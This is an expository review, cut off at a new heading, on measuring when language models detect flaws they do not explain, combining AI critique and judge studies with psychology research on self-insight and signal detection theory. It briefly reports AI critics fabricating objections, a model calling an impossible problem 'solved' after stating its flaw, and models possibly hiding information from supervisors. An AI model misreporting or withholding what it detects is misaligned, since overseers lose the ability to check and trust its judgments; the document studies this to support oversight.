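# Measuring What an AI Model Detects but Cannot or Will Not Explain

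## Detecting a flaw and explaining it are different abilities

A language model can give a verdict on a piece of work, such as that an answer contains an error, and it can write an explanation that names the error. A model may flag flawed answers fairly reliably and still fail to identify what is wrong with them. Psychologists have studied the same split in human experts since the 1960s. This split now matters in practice for AI because developers routinely use language models to evaluate the output of other language models.

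Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize aspects of a text, judge whether a summary contained flaws, and write critiques of it. In one example, a model wrote that a short story about a couple after an accident had two layers of tension, the mystery of the accident and a quarrel in which the woman holds on to some anger. It then scored its summary 0.879 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely flawed. It also wrote eight critiques, of which a human rater accepted two: that the story has only one layer of tension, and that nothing in it shows the woman to be angry. One rejected critique was that the summary misrepresents the text, with no example of a misrepresentation. The high score was correct, but a reader shown one of the eight critiques at random would have had a one in four chance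 of learning why.

Radiologists offer a human parallel. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate each one from 0 (confident normal) to 100 (confident abnormal). Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer, but these images showed no visible sign of it, so the specialists had no lesion to point to. The typical specialist rated such an image as more abnormal than a normal one between 55 and 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For images with a current cancer, the figure was 81 percent. The effect for images without visible cancer is small, but *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found it again in radiologists and not in untrained viewers, and unlimited viewing time changed little.

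Part of the gap in such studies may come from counting lucky guesses as detections. Earlier experiments had found that radiologists could detect an abnormality at a glance but mark its location no better than chance. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, repeated the task with 12 experienced readers and found some knowledge of location even on the hard images, where readers correctly marked 10.8 percent of the masses they had detected in a quarter of a second, against 4.4 percent by chance. They also considered a reader who can locate every mass he or she detects. Such a reader would still sometimes guess "mass" and be right, which would look like detection without location, and they calculated how often this would happen. On the hard images, lucky guesses could account for all the apparent cases. A language model that gives a correct verdict without a reason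 may also have guessed. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the results on images with no visible lesion, since those contained nothing to locate.

### The terms

Detection, which some papers call discrimination, means telling cases of one kind from cases of another, such as flawed answers from sound ones, whether or not the judge gives a reason. It shows only over many cases: a model that called every answer flawed would have been right about the story summary too. (In the ten examples that Saunders and colleagues picked at random, the scores ran from 0.178 to 0.921, so 0.879 was high for this model.)

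A cue is an observable feature of a case that a judge may use, such as the length of a review or an applicant's income. Articulation means stating the cue that a detection relies on. A critique is a written statement of a specific flaw in an answer, which a reader can check; the complaint that an answer "misrepresents the text" barely qualifies. A model can articulate its cue without writing a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may recognize who wrote an answer from the writing style, and guess that some writers make more mistakes than others. A model that reported this would have fully articulated its cue, but it would not have written a critique, because it would not have identified a specific flaw in the answer.

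A language model's verdict can be a score instead of a yes or no. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can ask the model whether an answer contains flaws, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Saunders and colleagues obtained their 0.879 in this way. Such a score can rank answers even if the model would write "Yes" about all of them.

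A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, may leave out whatever decided the answer. A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes as it reads, and a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers to test what information they contain. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

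### Four combinations

A model may or may not detect a flaw and may or may not give a reason, and each of the four combinations leaves the reader in a different position.

| | The model gives a reason | The model gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| **It detects a flaw** | The reader can check the flaw and correct it | The reader has a warning and must search alone |
| **It detects no flaw** | The reader may chase an error that does not exist, or read praise for one that does | Any flaw passes unnoticed |

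A model can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason, and a test that scores only the verdict will count this as a success. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven AI judges choose between a sound answer and a version with one planted error. When judges chose correctly on a set of hard items, their rationales identified the error between 44 percent of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5). These samples were very small, and the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11 to 78 percent. The models are also at least a year old, so the figures establish that the mismatch occurs but are weak evidence of how common it is today. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) looks for the same mismatch in models that judge whether code has security vulnerabilities.

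One remedy is to grade the reason along with the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests AI judges on answers that cite outdated documents. A judge gets credit only if it names the outdated document and explains that a newer one has replaced it. Reporting a "content error" in the same document earns no credit. The paper uses the term "bare pass" for a reply that reports no findings about a faulty answer, which is the case in the lower right corner of the table.

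A model can easily write a fluent explanation of a flaw it hasn't detected. Saunders and colleagues made their model write critiques even of answers that might be perfect. It scored a one-sentence answer about Bach's motets at only 0.178, then wrote three critiques, all of which the rater rejected. One was that the answer could be clearer in its use of pronouns, although it contains none. The model wrote the identical sentence about another answer without pronouns, on a different text.

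Newer models can do this more persuasively. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument and asserted no flaw in any of ten runs. The experimenters then tested it with ten notes saved from earlier conversations, such as one in which a user had asked for harsh criticism, and it asserted a flaw with each note. It had praised one step for rejecting a false choice, but now called that step a straw man. The argument had not changed, so the note caused the objection. A model can also praise a flaw. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) describes a product photograph in which every human reviewer wanted more of the product in focus, while a small model praised the blur as a pleasing effect.

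Some replies do not fit the table. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one impossible. In 11 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem, and still reported the original as "solved". Anyone who scored only the verdict would have concluded that the model had missed the flaw.

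### Why a model may stay silent

A model may detect a flaw through a feature it has no words for. Saunders and colleagues point out a similar problem in humans: most people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a certain photograph of a cat does not show a dog. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites work by Gurnee and colleagues that identified a small part of a model's internal representations that the model can verbalize. If that is right, features outside this part may influence a verdict without ever appearing in an explanation.

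A model can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock trained probes on six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and their post-trained versions as they read German texts, some written by people and some by AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, but the models did not when asked, and they often judged the human texts more likely to be AI-written. Here even the verdict was unreliable, and only someone with access to the models' internals could discover that they had the information.

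Some tests did not ask the model to identify the flaw. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four then rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, though performance on the valid problems fell for three models. Because the label and the request changed together, the test cannot separate their effects.

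Finally, a model may withhold what it has detected because its training or instructions reward leaving it out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the announcement of the critique study, mentions models that could attempt to mislead their supervisors or hide information. It also says that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate", which leaves the cause open. A missing critique looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ, since asking a better question won't help if the model has no words for the feature it detected.

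### What an overseer can do with a reason

The gap matters most to people who rely on AI to check AI. An overseer can act on a stated flaw. In another example from Saunders and colleagues, a deliberately misleading summary stated that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, and the model's critique was that they had taken her father. Anyone with the passage can check that in a minute. People in the study found the planted flaw in misleading summaries 45 percent of the time when they saw the model's critiques, and 27 percent of the time when they didn't. With a score of 0.879, the overseer has nothing to look up and must decide whether to trust it without knowing whether it reflects a real error or the writer's style.

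Saunders and colleagues add a more speculative argument. Suppose there is a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. People cannot label code as having it, so their labels cannot teach a model to detect it. But a model that writes critiques might point to the vulnerability, and a person might then be able to confirm it.

This works only as far as people can check what the model writes. The AI critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sometimes fabricated objections to correct answers. AI judges that rejected correct answers also gave arguments for doing so, and on rule-finding puzzles they had typically derived a slightly wrong rule first. An overseer who cannot test such an objection is no better off than with only a score, and may be worse off because the objection sounds like evidence.

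### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study visual perception, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. It describes a judge who must infer something hidden from cues that can be observed. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and rainfall. The cues stand between the judge and the hidden fact like a lens. Each cue has a validity, which is the strength of its relation to the fact, and the judge relies on each cue to a greater or lesser degree. Achievement is how well the judgments agree with the facts. It can be low because the available cues are poor, or because the judge neglects good ones or uses them inconsistently.

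Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to expert judgment. In Hammond's 1955 example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. For each of these cues, Hammond could then compare how well it predicted the patients' test scores with how well it predicted the psychologists' estimates. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes this work as the precursor of much policy capturing, which uses many of a judge's decisions to estimate how much weight the judge gives each cue.

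For a model that checks summaries, the hidden fact is whether a summary is flawed, and the cues might include its length, its style, or a name that does not match the passage. Laubrock divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps, in which the model first encodes the cues in its internal states and then reads those states out into an answer. Researchers can only infer which cues human judges use from their judgments, but they can also examine a language model's internal states. The lens model does not include the judge's own account of the cues, which articulation adds to the comparison.

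Researchers first score detection over many cases, because an explanation can only be missing if the model detected something. They then score the explanations, find the cues that drive the model's verdicts, and compare those cues and their weights with the reasons the model states. Where the cues and reasons differ, researchers look inside the model for where the information is lost and test whether the model is unable or unwilling to state it. They can then try to narrow the gap between detection and explanation, and measure whether they succeeded.

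## What studies of human experts found about self-reported reasons

Psychologists first compared stated reasons with actual cues by studying clinicians. By the late 1950s they could predict many of a clinician's judgments with a simple formula and compare that formula with the clinician's own explanation. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) made this comparison for a handful of judges, two of whom rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each person. Hoffman used policy capturing, with regression, to find each judge's captured weights. The judges also divided 100 points among the pieces of information by how important they thought each had been, which gave their stated weights. Self-insight is usually measured by the agreement between the captured and stated weights.

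The formula's predictions correlated 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and 0.83 with the second's. The second judge's stated weights agreed closely with the captured ones, but the first judge was clearly off on three of the nine. A poor statistical fit can't explain those errors, because the formula predicted the first judge's ratings about as well as that judge's own consistency allowed.

Hoffman also tried building a formula from a judge's own account. Psychologist D had explained in a long interview how he judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for patterns, and that some scores mattered only in pairs and only when both were extreme. A formula with these features correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, but one that just added up the weighted scores did slightly better, at 0.91. D had also overstated the importance of both pairs. Hoffman suggested that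 people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned that this result came from one judge.

A formula that predicts judgments need not describe how the judge reached them. Hoffman made this point by borrowing the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, two different-looking formulas can give identical predictions, in which case no number of judgments will show which one the judge uses. When stated and captured weights disagree, the captured weights may better predict the judge's next decision without being the judge's "real" reasons.

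Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies of this kind in 1971. Most had tested clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers who assessed shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor and that every study that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between stated and captured weights. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, call this a fair assessment, but point out that almost all of the studies also found some agreement, and question whether even the agreement shows insight.

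### Reasons that an outsider could have guessed

Clinicians and stockbrokers learn in training how much each factor should count, so they could state roughly the right weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain most of their own judgments in a similar way. On their account, people infer what caused a judgment from general beliefs about what would plausibly cause it, rather than observing the cause, and they are right when those beliefs happen to fit the case.

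In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

People also cite causes that had no effect. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. An older experiment by Norman Maier shows both errors. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and many solved the problem soon after Maier casually set one cord swinging. Some had earlier seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had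 found to be useless. All of these subjects credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their experiments are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general. They admit this, and add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

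If people infer their reasons from common beliefs, an outsider who shares those beliefs should identify the reasons equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application file for a crisis counselor job. Different versions of the file varied the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, and whether she had been in a car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

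| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers reported very accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good (0.98). For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

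Nisbett and Wilson suggest similar controls for studies of experts. Researchers could ask for the weights before the expert has seen any cases, or ask what weights the average or ideal colleague would use, or what weights the expert learned in training. An expert's self-report would show insight only to the extent that it was more accurate than these answers, and Nisbett and Wilson expected little difference. They say a stockbroker's guess about a neighboring broker's weights might predict the weights inferred from the stockbroker's own decisions just as well. The same control would also be useful for language models, which learn from many human explanations and could state plausible weights without any access to how they actually weigh the evidence.

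The observer control has weaknesses. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five factors, and averaging over readers removes the individual quirks that only each reader could know about. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test. A reader who remembers being impressed by the applicant's grades will give the same answer as an observer who assumes that grades matter. The control can therefore show that a report is not evidence of insight, but it cannot rule out that the reader has some.

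Nisbett and Wilson also expect reports to be right when the real influence is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. They expect people to be least accurate about influences that seem irrelevant to the judgment, such as the order in which they saw the options, and about things that did not happen, such as a friendly gesture that never came.

### Doctors who named more cues than they used

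*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) reported much more detailed data on a decision British doctors make in their daily work. In the study, 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth considered whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer, each described by 13 cues, and marked how likely they would be to prescribe. The researchers generated the patients at random so that the cues were nearly independent, which makes their effects easier to separate. Straight afterwards, an interviewer went through the list of cues and asked the doctors in which direction each one had influenced them and how strongly, from 0 to 10.

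| Cue | Doctors whose decisions it detectably influenced (of 33) | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 31 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
| Smoking | 14 | 30 |
| Hypertension | 8 | 32 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6 | 28 |
| Patient's personality | 2 | 14 |

The average doctor claimed to have used about ten of the 13 cues, while the regressions detected about four. Part of this difference is statistical, since a weak influence can fail a significance test even with 130 cases. But the doctors' stated weights also differed greatly from the captured weights. Family history had a median stated weight of 7 out of 10 and cholesterol had 9, while their average captured weights were 0.06 and 0.38. A doctor who gives family history a 7 presumably expects it to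 change more prescriptions than it did.

When doctors misreported which cues they had used, they mostly claimed to have used cues they had not. When they said they had not used a cue, they were usually right. If language models err in the same way (a question for a later section), a model's denial that it used a cue would be more reliable than its claim that it did.

Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main cause, since nineteen doctors said openly that they were less likely to treat smokers, and a common comment was, in effect, why help people who won't help themselves. Many of the cues that doctors overclaimed were standard risk factors for heart disease. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these factors are relevant but find it too hard to weigh so many at once. They consider this more plausible than doctors claiming the factors to appear thorough.

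Later work suggested that doctors' stated weights come from what they look at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) recorded which information 30 family doctors chose to look at for each patient. The doctors' stated weights resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had influenced their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors know how much attention they pay to each cue. A doctor might remember checking the family history every time, but have prescribed the same drug whatever it showed.

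In the doctoral thesis *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) had already tested and rejected two other explanations. One was that the doctors had insight but couldn't state it, and the other was that the mismatch came from using a linear formula to describe nonlinear decisions. Harries did find support for the idea that stated weights partly reflect how people think they ought to decide, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson had proposed.

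Having too many cues can't fully explain why people misstate their weights, because they also do so when there are only a few. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a 1973 study by Balke, Hammond and Meyer of a strike at the Dow Chemical Company. Six of the original negotiators, three from each side, rated 25 possible contracts that differed on just four issues, such as the wage increase and the number of strikers to be recalled. Their stated weights did not match the weights captured from their ratings very closely. Twenty-five ratings give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, so some of the mismatch may be noise. The negotiators were also confident that they understood the priorities of their counterparts, whom they had known for years, but they were wrong.

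### Picking out one's own policy

Judges may know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty had 40 accounting students rate 160 job offers, each with 19 attributes. Eleven of the students returned for a second session and tried to find their own weights in a table of the weights inferred from all 40 students' ratings. Doherty and colleagues report that seven succeeded, when guessing would most likely have produced no successes. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) replicated and extended the result. Doherty and colleagues compare the task to recognizing one's own face among photographs, which is easy even for someone who could not describe that face well in words and numbers.

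This is difficult to explain by common beliefs alone, since a student could not use beliefs that everyone shares to pick out her own weights from 40 sets. She must have known something about herself, but she may have known it before the experiment. A student who has always cared about salary more than her friends do could look for a high weight on salary without having noticed anything about how she rated the offers. One or two distinctive weights may be enough to find the right row, so she could succeed and still misstate most of the other 17 or 18. The eleven who returned were also volunteers, and perhaps more interested in their own decisions than the rest.

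Harries, Evans and Dennis gave 32 of the Plymouth doctors a similar task, asking them to identify their own policies in sets that included other doctors' policies. The doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights captured from their decisions. This fits the idea that captured weights mean something to the people they describe. It also suggests that the stated weights did not reflect a stable view the doctors had of their own policies, because they should recognize such a view more easily than the output of a regression.

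Recognizing a policy is a different skill from stating it, and the judges in one of Doherty's own studies stated theirs badly. Roose and Doherty had 42 university faculty members assign salaries to profiles of their colleagues, using 28 variables. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each variable. For all 40, the weights inferred from their decisions predicted salary decisions held out of the analysis better than their stated weights did.

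Some of the apparent lack of insight may come from the measurements. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that every such comparison relies on two reconstructions of the judge's policy, one by the researcher from the decisions and one by the judge from introspection. A mismatch can come from a fault in either. The researcher may have fitted the wrong kind of formula, or asked for the weights in a way that the judge couldn't use. John and Edwards (1978) catalog several ways to ask, including ranking the cues and comparing them in pairs, and Cook and Stewart (1975) compared seven. A single set of ratings from 0 to 10 is therefore not conclusive evidence of what a judge knows.

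People have reported their reasons more accurately in studies with simpler tasks and more careful questions. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had volunteers learn to predict an outcome from four cues and asked them during the task how much they were relying on each one. The volunteers had accurate knowledge of the cues and of how they were using them. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people could often describe quite accurately how they had weighed the attributes of the options in a choice. These results are evidence against the general claim that people cannot report their weights, but they do not show that the Plymouth doctors could have reported theirs. The doctors had more to keep track of, with 13 cues, and their medical education gave them more ready-made reasons to offer.

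### When knowledge counts as unreportable

Someone who fails to state a reason may not have it, or may have been asked the wrong question. In 1994, Shanks and St. John set two requirements for calling knowledge unreportable. The question must ask for the knowledge the person used, and it must be as sensitive as the performance test to any knowledge that affects performance.

The stocking experiment may fail the first requirement. Nisbett and Wilson speculate that shoppers habitually hold off on the items they see first and favor those they see later. A shopper who did this might have known that she went along the row and settled on the last pair. She could still honestly deny that its position on the table had influenced her, because position was never part of her reasoning. She might have given a different answer if asked about the order in which she had compared the pairs.

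Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how much people's reports depend on the sensitivity of the question. The experimenters had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer ("Tide" in this example) from 10 to 20 percent. When the experimenters asked an open question about why the students had given their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. An experimenter who asked only the open question would have concluded that almost nobody could report the influence.

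The specific question also produced false reports. For one target word, the number of students who said the pairs had influenced them was 2.4 times the number who had probably been influenced, while for another word nobody reported an influence. A question that mentions the cue draws out more real knowledge but also more guesses, so it needs a control for people who would say yes anyway.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), also require that the measure of awareness be reliable and that researchers ask soon after the decision, before people forget. In *Authors' Response*, their reply to commentators, Shanks and Newell describe their aim as questioning the common belief that unconscious influences often bias decisions. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, notes that the evidence that people are unaware of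 an influence is usually a null result, in which researchers looked for awareness and did not find it. A poor measure makes a null result more likely.

The Plymouth study holds up fairly well against these criticisms. The interviewer asked the doctors about the same cues they had seen, immediately after they made their decisions. An insensitive question would lead doctors to leave out cues they had used, but their main error was claiming cues they had not used. Better questions might reduce that error, but low sensitivity doesn't explain it.

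The psychologist Zoltan Dienes and colleagues use two tests that rely on confidence instead of explanations. The guessing criterion uses only the answers a person calls guesses. If these are right more often than chance, the person has knowledge they are unaware of having. The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy over many answers. If the person does better than chance but is no more confident when right than when wrong, this also indicates unconscious knowledge. The radiologists who rated mammograms after half a second could take both tests. They would meet the guessing criterion if they said they were guessing about the images without visible cancer, but still rated the images of women who later developed it as more abnormal.

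These tests are easier to run than an interview about reasons, but they show only whether people know that they know something. A clinician can be confident and correct and still be unable to name the cue. The results also depend on what each person means by "guess". Someone who calls every uncertain answer a guess will seem to have a lot of unconscious knowledge.

### What people say they want from AI responses

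The same measurement problems arise when people evaluate AI. Developers train models on human ratings of responses, and they increasingly let users say what kind of response they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared such stated preferences with ratings, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity in an AI response. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

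Answer length, which the survey did not cover, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for the prompt, the model and other features of the text. Lists and headings were also associated with higher scores, and refusals with lower ones.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each attribute with a simple feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for "factual and informative". Stated priorities initially seemed to make little difference, changing the weight of these features by only 0.08 points on average (statistically indistinguishable from zero), but most of the features were poor measures of what readers perceived. Length was related to how factual people found an answer, but the density of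 numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to it.

The result changed when the researchers scored each model on an attribute by how strong other participants had found it. The average effect of stated priorities was now 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so it was not just a general liking for good models. An analyst with only the first set of measures would have concluded that these people had no insight into their preferences. The second set also has limits, because it averages over many raters and because models that people found strong on one attribute tended to be strong on all of them.

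Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the surveyed attributes did not predict how they weighted length. The software that searched the comments for such requests found only about a fifth of them, so the evidence comes mostly from people who made their requests explicitly.

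Participants also rated their reasons for choosing their favorite answer. These ratings closely followed how good they thought the answer was on the corresponding attribute, and were only weakly related to measured features such as length. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be describing her impression correctly without knowing that the answer's length helped create it. In the lens model's terms, she reports the quality she inferred but not the cue she inferred it from.

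The study cannot show how well any one participant knew their own weights. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and when the researchers estimated a person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. By contrast, the accounting students had each rated 160 job offers before trying to recognize their own policy.

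## Measuring how well the model detects

A test of detection needs many cases for which the researchers know the right verdict. Usually half of the cases are flawed and half are sound, because if 90 percent were flawed, a critic that flagged every case would be right 90 percent of the time. A common method is to take sound answers and plant one error in a copy of each. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this with 600 logical arguments. They gave models the premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, once with the true conclusion and once with a version that differed by a single edit, such as a negation.

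The planted errors have to be plausible. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a model asked about the French capital can dismiss "Banana" far more easily than "London". They also trained models on invented facts and then on updated versions with new answers. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but confirmed both answers when asked about each separately. A test that paired the new answer with a random wrong one could easily have missed that the models still accepted the old answer.

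### Turning a verdict into a score

A yes-or-no answer discards most of the information in a model's verdict, since a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 51 percent will usually write the same word as one that gives it 99 percent. Researchers therefore often use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". With the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 from the earlier example, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. A value of zero means the two words are equally likely.

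Models may also favor an option because of its position in the question, so researchers ask the question twice, swapping the order of the options, and average the results. Suppose a model's log-odds for "flawed" are 1.4 when that word comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The average, 0.8, is the model's preference for "flawed" without the effect of position, which added 0.6 in the first order and subtracted 0.6 in the second.

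Laubrock scored verdicts on German texts in this way and took two more precautions. Models treat a word with a leading space as a different token from the same word without one, so Laubrock added the probabilities of both. Laubrock also left out of the main comparisons any condition where the two answer words had a combined probability below 30 percent, because the model was then more likely to write something else. The choice of answer words also affects the scores. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary letters B and A, a 4-billion-parameter model's scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one of the two option orders.

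The usual summary of such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of flawed answers that a critic flags against the share of sound answers that it flags, at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a random flawed answer has a higher score than a random sound one. If two flawed answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two sound ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the flawed answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The 81 percent for radiologists who glimpsed mammograms with a current cancer is a figure of this kind. An AUC is also how often a critic would pick the sound answer from a pair in which one is flawed, so it can be compared with results from tests in which the critic chooses the better of two answers.

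### Sensitivity and criterion

AUC measures how well a critic ranks answers, but not where it sets the cutoff between flawed and sound ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a judge who answers yes when the evidence on a trial exceeds a cutoff. The evidence varies from case to case, so flawed and sound answers produce two overlapping distributions. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the judge's cutoff to the point where the two distributions cross.

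Two rates are enough to calculate both. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound answers that it flags. The function z gives the point on the standard normal distribution below which a given proportion of values fall, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a critic flags 80 of 100 flawed answers and 30 of 100 sound ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is about 1.37 and c is about −0.16. The negative c means the critic is slightly biased toward flagging. Researchers then reword the question, perhaps to ask about "serious" flaws, and the critic flags 50 flawed answers and about 9 sound ones.

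| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Reworded question | 50 of 100 | about 9 of 100 | about 71% | 1.37 | +0.68 |

The critic can still tell flawed answers from sound ones as well as before, but its cutoff for flagging an answer is now higher. It therefore misses half of the flawed answers instead of a fifth, so a test that used only flawed answers would make it seem much worse. Lowering the cutoff would bring back the missing detections, along with the false alarms.

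Radiologists had this problem before the theory existed. In a 1949 address, Garland noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was later found to be partly because they used different criteria. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists were then told to check all the images with a liberal criterion first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a conservative one.

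With only 100 answers of each kind, these estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval around a d′ of 1.37 runs from about 1.0 to 1.7, so a test of this size can't distinguish critics of similar ability. The formula also fails if a critic flags all or none of the answers in a group, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count.

A deeper problem is that d′ assumes two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. This assumption can be tested with graded scores, but not with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well three models' answer probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones. In all 42 conditions the standard deviations were unequal, with a ratio between 0.52 and 0.84 rather than the 1 that d′ assumes. If the ratio for the critic in the example were 0.6, a rewording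 that cut its hits to 50 without changing its ability would leave only about 3 false alarms, and its d′ would rise from 1.37 to 1.93.

AUC doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, and it can rank models differently from a measure that does. Cacioli's fitted sensitivity index is higher for Mistral 7B than for Llama 3 8B (1.97 versus 1.39), while AUC is higher for Llama (0.77 versus 0.71). Cacioli warns that the fitted value for Mistral depends heavily on how the scores are grouped. Calculating AUC from graded scores first is therefore safer. Those who want a d′ can then convert the AUC with d′ = √2 · z(AUC), as Laubrock does. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to the d′ of 1.37 in the example.

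The criterion, c, also needs careful interpretation when critics differ in ability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, used a second method to estimate each model's threshold for acting. The ranking by c agreed only moderately with the ranking by this threshold (0.77), but dividing c by d′ raised the agreement to 0.99.

### Written answers, answer probabilities and internal states

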